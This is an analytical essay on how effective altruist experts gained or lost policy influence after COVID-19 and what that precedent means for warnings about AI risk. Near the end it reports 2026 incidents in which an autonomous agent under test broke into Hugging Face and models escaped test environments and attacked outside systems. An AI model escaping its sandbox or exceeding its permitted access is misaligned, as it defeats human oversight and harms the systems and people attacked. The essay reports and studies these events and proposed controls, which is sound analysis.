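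RAND carried out the first assessment and published it in October 2024. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the following decade. It expected the danger from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI to grow or stay high, and found that the chance of an asteroid strike or supervolcanic eruption had not changed. It did not combine the risks into one probability of disaster because the evidence for some of them was much too thin.

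The homeland security department's choice of RAND is weak evidence of the network's influence. Jason Matheny, who had published on human extinction in 2007, was head of RAND by then. But RAND already ran a research centre for the department under a long-term contract, so the department could have chosen it without seeking a sympathetic author.

The act costs little and sets no minimum level of food stocks, protective equipment or anything else. An agency can complete an assessment without making anyone safer. Supporters could reasonably answer that governments rarely prepare for dangers they have never studied. Still, agreement on a study was much easier to get than the $30 billion for preparedness.

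### America's DNA screening rules

A group of large DNA suppliers agreed on their own screening standards in 2009, and the US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 asking companies to screen orders. In January 2020, just before the pandemic, NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a common global system. None of these steps made screening compulsory, and COVID-19 did not change that.

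The change came in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that told the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Under the framework, published in April 2024, researchers with federal money would have to buy these materials only from suppliers that declared they followed it. The suppliers would check sequences and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records.

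The framework at first covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the individual units of DNA and RNA. From October 2026, that minimum was to fall to 50. The lower minimum makes it harder to avoid detection by ordering small pieces and joining them, but it also produces more false alarms, because short stretches of a harmless organism's genome can resemble part of a dangerous one's.

The order also provides the best American evidence of influence. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had played an important part in drafting it. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. People funded by the network were evidently close to the drafting while the White House was looking for practical ways to reduce the risks from AI. This does not show that RAND wrote the section on DNA, however, and the screening proposal was already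 more than a decade old. The institutes, the suppliers and several federal agencies had all supported some version of it.

Two studies showed why voluntary screening was not enough. In the first, with the FBI's approval, a team that included Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Open Philanthropy grantee SecureBio, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In the second, which *Science* published in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins. Screening software missed some of the new sequences because they differed too much from the originals. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

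President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The screening framework stayed in place at first, but on 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new version was supposed to be stricter and include checks on whether suppliers were screening. The deadline passed in August without a replacement, which left suppliers unsure what the government wanted from them.

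In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It proposed enforcing this instead of relying on suppliers' promises, and having suppliers share information about suspicious customers, because someone turned away by one company can try another.

An executive order can influence companies only through researchers who depend on federal money, so a privately funded buyer can still go to a supplier that does not screen orders. Closing this gap requires a law, and Congress has considered several bills. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which two Democrats introduced in 2023, did not pass. In early 2026 the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department write rules for every supplier,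 whoever the customer is.

Screening therefore has support from both parties and from the last two presidents. It is cheap, and most of the large suppliers already do it and would like their competitors to bear the same cost. The network can fairly claim credit for sustaining the proposal and developing the tools to carry it out. Governments then took it up more out of fear of AI than because of the memory of COVID-19.

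### Who restricted gain-of-function research?

The same May 2025 order placed the strongest American restrictions yet on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments are those that could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say these experiments help scientists recognise dangerous mutations and prepare vaccines. Critics say the benefits have been small and a single accident could start a pandemic.

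Some of the critics belonged to the network or worked closely with it. Marc Lipsitch helped organise a campaign by scientists in 2014, after researchers made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The Obama administration paused funding for some of these experiments that October. The first Trump administration replaced the pause with a review process in December 2017, but few projects went through it.

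In December 2022 Lipsitch, Tom Inglesby, Anita Cicero and other specialists argued in *Science* for much broader oversight. A federal advisory board made similar recommendations a few weeks later. The Biden administration responded in May 2024 with a policy that covered more pathogens and gave universities and funding agencies clearer duties. This is a fairly good example of expert influence, since several of the specialists had been making the argument for a decade and officials adopted a good part of it. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

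Trump's order, signed the day before, cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such work at home until officials had written a stricter policy, due within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research grants for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to oversee research without federal funding, as biosecurity specialists had long wanted.

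The political push for the order came mainly from people who believed that COVID-19 had started in a Wuhan laboratory. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), stood beside Trump as he signed it. Both had attacked the public health establishment during the pandemic. House Republicans had concluded in December 2024 that the virus probably came from a laboratory, and the White House had turned the government's COVID-19 website into a page promoting that explanation. Senator Rand Paul had been campaigning for a new federal board that could block risky experiments. Outside government, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had helped found Biosafety Now, which lobbied for tighter rules.

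Most of these people had little to do with effective altruism, but there were some connections. Esvelt testified beside Ebright at a hearing that Paul arranged in August 2022. He argued that research to identify viruses capable of causing pandemics was dangerous even if no laboratory ever had an accident, because potential attackers could learn from the published results which ones to make. He did not base this case on how COVID-19 began. He had also criticised DEEP VZN, a $125 million federal programme to find unknown viruses in wild animals. The government closed it in 2023, after White House officials had raised concerns of their own. Gerald Parker, who led the White House's biosecurity work when Trump signed the order, had advised the commission that grew out of the Blue Ribbon panel.

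The order met several of the network's aims. It restricted the experiments that worried Lipsitch, promised real penalties and also covered DNA screening. But the specialists had wanted careful review of individual projects, with clear definitions, so that useful work could continue. The order defined dangerous research broadly, and that summer the NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the September deadline for the new policy, so scientists had to work out what was allowed from a definition written for a temporary pause.

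The administration also rejected much of what the institutes had asked for besides these restrictions. The Johns Hopkins centre's Clade X goals had included faster vaccines and stronger public health as well as a strategy on dangerous research. Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization on the day he returned to office, and his health department made cuts to vaccine research and the CDC.

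## Were the gains due to having been right?

Some people and groups in the network gained from the pandemic, including the specialists who took White House posts in 2021 and the think tank whose approval British ministers wanted in 2023. But this may not have been because they had been right. Donors had given some of them a lot of money, several had worked with governments for years, and almost anyone who understood epidemics was in demand in 2020. We would expect different evidence under each of these explanations.

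| Explanation | Who should gain | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | People with the best forecasts, whatever their credentials | Once events prove them right | While people remember the warnings and later forecasts hold up |
| Philanthropic money | Groups with large grants, in any field | After the grants arrive, with or without a disaster | While the funding continues |
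| Credentials held before 2020 | People who had already served in or advised governments | At once, because officials already know them | Until the government or its priorities change |
| General demand for pandemic expertise | Epidemic specialists of all kinds, including those who gave no warning | During the emergency | Until attention fades |

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had all four advantages, so we cannot use it to separate these explanations. Groups that had only some of them are more useful, but there are very few. No equally well-connected institute dismissed the danger before 2020, so nobody can measure how much the warnings added. Officials rarely explain why they chose one adviser over another. A handful of cases can show that an advantage was not enough by itself, or that a group did well without it, but not how much each one contributed.

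### Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had given warnings and had rich donors, but no long history in public health. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough writes that FHI's biological threats team was drawing attention to the epidemic in Wuhan before the first lockdowns, and calls the pandemic "a vindication of a sort". In 2021 Boris Johnson quoted Toby Ord at the United Nations, though in a speech about climate change.

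Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had frozen its hiring in late 2020. The faculty had also stopped it from raising money, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. The Oxford Times quoted a harsher phrase from the institute's final report, "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy".

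Oxford gave a different reason, telling Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. In public, it said only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute. There had also been a scandal in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that he did not hold racist views. It told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email may have contributed to the closure, but it cannot have caused a hiring freeze that began two years before the email came to light.

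Ough's interviews suggest that the institute and the faculty had got on badly for years. Institute staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account. The faculty was annoyed by staff who used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and a former colleague wrote that the institute had constantly suffered for being uncooperative. The faculty also valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, whereas Sandberg (2024) concedes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's way of choosing topics "did not optimize for standard academic reward". The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still open when Ough published his history in November 2024.

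Donors were willing to give more money, but the university would not let the institute raise it. The institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

The Johns Hopkins centre belongs to a school of public health, where research on epidemics is routine. Its early advice on masks was poor and the index it helped produce misjudged the United States, but its staff still received government posts. If accuracy had decided who gained, the centre should have lost some standing for these mistakes. Earlier credentials explain the difference between the two institutes much better than accuracy does.

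But a philosophy faculty's opinion of the institute is weak evidence of what government officials thought. People also kept their standing when they left. Cassidy Nelson had moved from the institute to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience by 2023, when the British government quoted her in its press release on biological security.

General demand for expertise also explains much of the gain. In November 2020 Joe Biden made Marcella Nunez-Smith, who studied inequality in health care, a co-chair of his COVID-19 advisory board. In 2022 he put Ashish Jha, a physician and the dean of Brown University's public health school, in charge of the White House response. Neither got the job through the effective altruist network. The timing also fits this explanation, since the network's main White House appointees had left by mid-2022, and campaigners in California found that year that voters had lost interest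 in the pandemic.

### AI advisers without an AI disaster

In 2023, people in the same network who worried about AI gained at least as much access as the biosecurity specialists had, although AI had caused nothing comparable to COVID-19. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that RAND had helped to draft. Soon afterward, in November, Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes to test advanced systems.

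Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October, described how some of this access worked. Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022, to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead his work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal was planning a licensing system for AI companies, and a fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI.

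Critics saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Other critics feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from biased or intrusive AI systems already in use.

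Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risks, or send fellows to chosen offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. But it had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it wanted a range of views. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. RAND said its rules stopped funders from influencing its conclusions. Its chief executive, Matheny, had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but VentureBeat reported that he left at the end of 2023.

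Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for *Fortune*, called the influence covert. That slightly overstates it, because Horizon named its fellows on its website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a better complaint. He thought that paying the fellows through Horizon hid their connection to Open Philanthropy.

Money explains much of the gain, because it put people in the right offices before most of Congress had thought about the subject. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million since 2019 to the Georgetown technology centre that Matheny founded. But the offices also had to want the help. Both supporters and critics told Politico that Congress had too few staff who understood technology, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had increased senators' need for them.

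ChatGPT also complicates the comparison, because people in the network had been saying for years that AI would advance quickly, and it did. In Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), another Politico investigation, the economist Samuel Hammond credited effective altruists with being "way ahead of the curve on AI". So the AI case shows that a group can gain access without a disaster, but it doesn't show that the group's foresight was irrelevant.

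Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy used COVID-19 to defend the work on AI, telling Politico that people had once derided pandemic prevention as speculative, "but as COVID emerged we wished we had done more sooner". This was a reasonable argument for taking untested warnings seriously, but none of the senators Politico quoted gave the network's record on pandemics as a reason for listening to it about AI. Mitt Romney said expert testimony had frightened him, and Mike Rounds said he lay awake thinking about AI-assisted biological war.

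The gains did not last as long as the grants, which suggests that money alone did not decide standing. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name that June, even as Open Philanthropy's spending on AI more than doubled over the year. Prominence also attracted richer opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were calling AI safety advocates "doomers" and accusing them of holding back American progress.

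### What the public knew

Voters probably did not reward the network for its pandemic warnings, because few are likely to have heard of them. No published poll seems to have asked about the warnings, but surveys have found little awareness of effective altruism itself. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism. That figure is unreliable, because 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. When people had to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1% to 2% showed that they knew what it was.

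Open Philanthropy was also little known. Four per cent of adults said they had heard of it, compared with 59% for the Gates Foundation. The share who said they had heard of Nick Bostrom was about the same as for a made-up name. These figures date from five years after the pandemic began, but polls since 2022 have found similarly low awareness of the movement.

The best-known warning was probably Event 201, the coronavirus simulation of October 2019. It brought its hosts credit, but conspiracy theorists also claimed that they had planned the pandemic.

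Officials knew more than the public but seldom mentioned the warnings when explaining their decisions. Oliver Dowden credited two parliamentary committees for ideas in Britain's 2023 strategy. NTI's leaders made the statement that most directly linked an appointment to foresight, while praising their own departing colleague.

FTX's collapse in November 2022 hurt effective altruism most among people who already knew it well. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 collection of surveys, reports that members' satisfaction with the movement fell by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10. More than 30% of members had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. But only 13 of 233 students who had come across effective altruism brought up FTX or Sam Bankman-Fried.

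The American public also knew too little about the movement to change its mind much. In the 2025 survey, 65% to 70% of those who understood effective altruism viewed it favourably, and 20% to 28% unfavourably. People who had also heard of FTX gave it lower ratings. In *Pulse 2024*, an earlier survey in the same series, nine people alluded to FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of those with a negative view. Such small numbers are weak evidence of what voters think, and even weaker evidence of what officials think.

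Some people in the movement have heard that policy staff took the scandal especially hard, and friendly organisations have reportedly asked not to appear beside the movement in public. Nobody has surveyed officials on how common these reactions are. But the network had its most successful year in AI policy immediately after the collapse. The damage therefore did not stop governments from using its experts, though it may have made them less willing to mention where the experts came from.

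### How biosecurity professionals received them

Biosecurity specialists were better placed than voters to know who had given which warnings. If the pandemic had earned effective altruists much credit with these specialists, newcomers should have found it easier to be taken seriously. But about three years after COVID-19 began, an effective altruist who worked on the oversight of dangerous research at a US agency was advising newcomers on how to avoid being dismissed.

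Much of this advice was about word choice. A newcomer who complains to a virologist about "gain-of-function" research may lose the argument immediately, because much ordinary biology involves giving an organism a function or taking one away. The official had once criticised American "regulations" on risky research in front of someone who had helped write the rules. The rules were policies, not regulations, and the mistake could have ended a useful relationship.

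The official also warned newcomers not to assume that they were ahead of the field after reading *The Precipice* and a few online posts. Another researcher admitted making that assumption. This researcher had helped write a 2021 article arguing for checks on dangerous research at every stage, from the first idea to publication. The researcher had thought the proposal fairly new, but a federal advisory board had recommended it in 2007.

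The pandemic had made some of these conversations harder. Scientists and laboratory safety staff had received death threats during the dispute over the virus's origin, and many saw calls to ban their research as another attack. Some effective altruists replied that scientists who want to continue their experiments are not neutral judges of the danger. This argument had some merit but was unlikely to persuade people whose help they needed.

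Some professionals also objected to the movement's money. One biosecurity researcher in Washington, who asked to stay anonymous for fear of upsetting funders, told Bordelon that the movement's spread through the capital was "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University who had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins centre, called effective altruism a cult. She said her superiors at the centre had repeatedly pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated those grants, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks.

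Bordelon was looking for sceptics, and more than half a dozen spoke to him, so his article cannot show what most of the field thought. The official's advice has the opposite bias, because the official wanted newcomers to succeed. One reader thought that effective altruists in biosecurity were already more respectful of outside experts than effective altruists in other fields. Neither account suggests that professionals, who had also worried about pandemics before 2020, gave the newcomers much credit for having done so.

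## What does the precedent tell people who warn about AI risk?

Many people in the network that warned about pandemics also worry about advanced AI, and some of them saw COVID-19 as a rehearsal for an AI disaster. They had often hoped that a warning shot, meaning a harmful event short of the worst case, would prompt action to prevent the worst case. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a warning shot would probably not change much. He thought COVID-19 had been a warning shot about biology and that governments had done almost nothing useful in response.

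### Soares's argument

His reasoning has four steps.

- Pandemic policy was a practice run for AI. In early 2021 Soares had advised effective altruists to do all they could to make governments handle biological risks sensibly.
- It was also the easier case. Governments themselves often pay for risky biological research, and Soares thought that only a handful of curious scientists really wanted it. AI companies have enormous profits at stake, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.
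- Despite a "valiant effort", the community had achieved "approximately nothing". There was no worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, the US government was still paying for it, and it was not putting serious money into better defences such as vaccine infrastructure.
- A warning shot will therefore probably not make governments do enough about AI.

Soares was arguing with people who thought government action on AI was essential and expected officials to become reasonable after a disaster. He wanted them to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021. He was not arguing with people who believe AI will go well without any help from governments, which is a consistent view.

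The third step was too strong even at the time. The G7 had endorsed the 100-day vaccine target, and by the end of 2022 Congress had passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act and ordered a study of global catastrophic risks. The United States has since restricted gain-of-function research, Soares's main test, though largely under pressure from people outside the network. But he was right about the expensive measures, since Congress had refused to fund the $30 billion preparedness plan.

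Several readers also asked what the valiant effort had involved. The Bankman-Fried brothers had spent heavily on lobbying and elections, but few other effective altruists had given much money or time to pandemic policy. One participant in Britain recalled that almost nobody else seemed to be starting work on it in 2020. If the effort was small, its failure is weak evidence about how governments would respond to a larger one.

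### One case among many

The simplest reply to Soares is that COVID-19 is a single case. Governments are large and uneven, so they can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. The reader who offered this reply still guessed that governments had only about a 10% chance of handling AI sensibly.

Others pointed to dangers that governments had dealt with. Governments fixed their computers before 2000 and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War, and it tracks asteroids that might hit the Earth. Most countries have destroyed their chemical weapons.

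Some of these successes are poor guides to AI, because few people badly wanted the thing that governments gave up. Industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and chemical weapons had proved disappointing in wars between major powers. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, since many states would have liked them and only a few have them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and could pressure their allies, whereas the most powerful countries are racing to build AI.

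A more useful reply than a general verdict on government competence was that governments respond to some kinds of threat better than others. They tend to act when a danger arrives suddenly, threatens the decision-makers themselves, makes a good political story, and has a remedy that officials already know how to apply, such as export controls and sanctions against China. This suggests that some AI disasters would produce quick action and others very little.

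### More time and more senior advisers

Soares had some sympathy for the argument that effective altruists had only recently begun to work on pandemic policy and would gain influence with age, as some would be senior officials in 20 years. The 2021 appointments support this, but the appointees, though senior, did not persuade Congress to provide the money. Gaining influence this way would also help with AI risk only if the advisers have 20 years to rise before AI becomes dangerous.

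A related reply was that Soares had given up too soon. Campaigners outside effective altruism expect a major reform to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, supported an eight-year, $100 million campaign before Congress allowed Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices. The person who gave this example also listed Sam Bankman-Fried's political donations and the FTX Future Fund among the signs that effective altruism's influence was growing. Campaigns that long need lasting donors, and FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

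The participant in Britain, who had worked for a parliamentary group on future generations, flatly disagreed with Soares about how hard the work was. The group had helped start the Lords committee on extreme risks, and officials had taken up a paper on the lessons of COVID-19 much more readily than its author expected. The author came away thinking that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. The British campaigners might have been lucky or used better methods, or their government might be easier to persuade. The campaigners also asked for less, which probably helped. Plans, committees and named ministers cost a government very little, whereas the Americans wanted tens of billions of dollars.

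Soares's defenders answered all of these replies by arguing that AI demands more than any government has ever achieved, so past successes are not enough. Effective altruists would need to show that they can make a government perform better than any has before. One defender quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, on why nuclear weapons are an easier problem than AI. In his analogy, AI is like a bomb that gives people more gold the higher they turn it up, but sets fire to the atmosphere at some unknown setting.

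This answer is consistent, but COVID-19 adds little support for it. People who think AI is harder than anything governments have managed would be pessimistic whatever had happened in 2020, while those who think modest rules might be enough have learned only that one government failed to fund one expensive plan. The two groups disagree mainly about how much AI safety requires, which the history of a pandemic cannot settle.

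### Krakovna's comparison with a gradual AI transition

Some AI safety researchers thought that a gradual change to very powerful AI, or "slow takeoff", would be safer than a sudden one because people would have time to react. Two years before Soares wrote his essay, their colleague Victoria Krakovna drew on the pandemic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) to argue that the extra time would help little if institutions wasted it.

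She used a definition of slow takeoff from another researcher, Paul Christiano, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19% a year over those four years, roughly six times the usual rate.

Krakovna compared the two cases under three headings, starting with learning from experience. Health authorities had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but people could spread COVID-19 without symptoms, so some of those lessons did not carry over. General AI might likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the usual precautions fail.

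Her second heading was warning signs. Western governments had at least a month's notice from China to buy protective equipment and prepare tests, but most did not. These were cheap steps against a familiar danger, so she doubted governments would do better with a less tangible one.

The third was consensus on the problem. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as a kind of flu. Anyone who responded in time had to act before most people agreed there was a problem, and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, because people could keep saying that each new system was not real AI. In the discussion that followed, she imagined a world with a robot in every home, where some people would dismiss the danger because their own robot had never tried to take over.

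### Is a virus anything like AI?

An AI safety researcher who summarised Krakovna's post for a newsletter raised several objections. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI allowed several years. The researcher also expected AI systems to misbehave for much the same underlying reasons as they grew stronger, so researchers could study those reasons early. And people can decide not to release a dangerous AI system, but they can't stop every new disease from appearing.

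The writer had also argued that COVID-19 created unfamiliar problems, but dropped this argument after another reader pointed out that governments had failed at familiar ones too. On prevention, Krakovna replied that better laboratory safety and less contact with wild animals would make pandemics rarer. The argument about time seems the strongest of the three, because a government that needs two months to respond to an emergency may still manage to pass a law in two years.

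Another reader thought the pandemic looked more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared abruptly, while AI in a slow takeoff would be doing visible work throughout the economy for years. Krakovna partly agreed and said she was not very confident in the comparison. She thought the response during 2020 was a guide to an AI transition lasting months, and the failure to prepare before 2020 was a better guide to one lasting years.

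Krakovna later added that Britain had delayed a lockdown when the Alpha variant appeared because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. However, she thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions could learn from small AI disasters how to handle larger ones, at least if the larger ones were similar.

A later post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, looked back on the whole pandemic and predicted a middling response to AI. Governments would neither ban the technology nor manage it well, people would have to rely on partial fixes, and misinformation would spread once AI became a political issue. One reader objected that a middling response is no comfort if nearly every way of mishandling AI ends in extinction, because the typical outcome would then be extinction too.

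### Two questions that need different evidence

Soares, Krakovna and their critics mostly wanted to know whether a disaster makes governments act. Some of the replies, especially the one about seniority, also assume that governments will listen to the people who predicted it. COVID-19 shows that governments can do one without doing much of the other. In 2021 specialists who had warned of a pandemic received posts while Congress was cutting the money they wanted, and the gain-of-function restrictions of 2025 owed more to other campaigners. AI-risk advocates had gained access in 2023 without a disaster.

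A good response to an AI disaster needs both a willing government and sound advice. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of getting both would be 25%. The advice would not have to come from the people who first warned of the risk, because other experts could learn quickly or reach the same view on their own. But a government that acts in a hurry without anyone who understands the problem may restrict the wrong things, as happened when health officials suspended tuberculosis projects under the gain-of-function order.

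### How AI differs from pandemics

Soares stressed that AI differs in the commercial interests involved, which are much larger now than in 2022. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that President Trump considers the AI industry critical to global competition and to the American stock market. No industry of that size depended on gain-of-function experiments. Pandemic preparedness suffered mostly from indifference, whereas AI rules have rich opponents who will pay to defeat them.

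The public is also less indifferent than it was in 2021, when hardly any voters were asking Congress for pandemic money. In an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But the poll combined AI with data centres, and someone who dislikes a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills may not care whether AI escapes human control.

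The advocates' financial interests also differ. Some of the most prominent people warning about AI run companies that build it, whereas staff at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not sell the viruses they warned about. Moskovitz also has a financial interest in AI through his investment in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Such ties give advocates technical knowledge and give politicians a reason to meet them, but they also let opponents say that the warnings are advertising or that the proposed rules would keep out smaller competitors.

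The kind of disaster also matters. COVID-19 did little to confirm the warning about engineered germs, but an AI accident could match predictions about AI much more closely. It may also have an obvious culprit, because a company can often trace an attack to its own model and a court can hold the company responsible, whereas investigators still dispute how the pandemic began.

### The incidents of 2026

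In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking ability internally. By November, models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems in dozens of cases, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that AI agents had attacked targets including governments and banks.

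AI-risk researchers had warned for years that a capable system might pursue a goal by means its makers had not approved, and these incidents resemble that prediction more closely than COVID-19 resembled an engineered plague. But the incidents damaged computer systems and caused no harm comparable to millions of deaths. The response to them can therefore show whether a fairly small warning shot moves governments, but not how governments would respond to a large one.

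Some of Soares's readers had expected a warning shot to influence companies first, perhaps by making them slow down for a year or two. One of them ran a prediction market on whether a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and in 2022 it stood at 7%. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He also delayed the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

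The readers had hoped for far more than six weeks. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), says that OpenAI also took steps to slow its work, but that both companies kept releasing their most advanced models. Anthropic released two in November, the month it went public. Amodei has said that stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable.

### The White House chose self-policing

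President Trump responded in September with an accord signed by the heads of six technology companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that Trump still rejects slowing AI, and that he and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for safeguards.

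After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the companies at the meeting. Most governments moved more slowly on pandemic preparedness, but these deadlines are voluntary, so a company that misses one breaks no law.

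### What Congress has proposed

Congress did not pass a law on AI safety in the months after the Hugging Face breach. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But by early December, members had introduced or drafted several serious bills.

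| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test AI models | Power to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Department could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
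| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | No new testing system | Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It would let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' abilities, and require a meaningful level of human oversight when they use AI to build better AI. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors had announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

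The AI Kill Switch Act came first, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it may not cover such an event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to customers. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Krakovna had worried that institutions would fail to apply old lessons to new problems, and here the drafters seem to have missed a current problem. They had probably started writing the bill before the disclosure, since two days is very little time to draft one.

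The FRONTIER Act offers a better before-and-after comparison. It grew out of a June draft, written before the breach became public, that would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The late November version would leave stricter state laws in place and require companies to disclose more about using AI to improve AI. Congress was therefore already working on AI legislation, and the proposals became tougher after the incidents. The elections could also explain some of this change, since the bill's original Republican co-author had not signed on to the new version.

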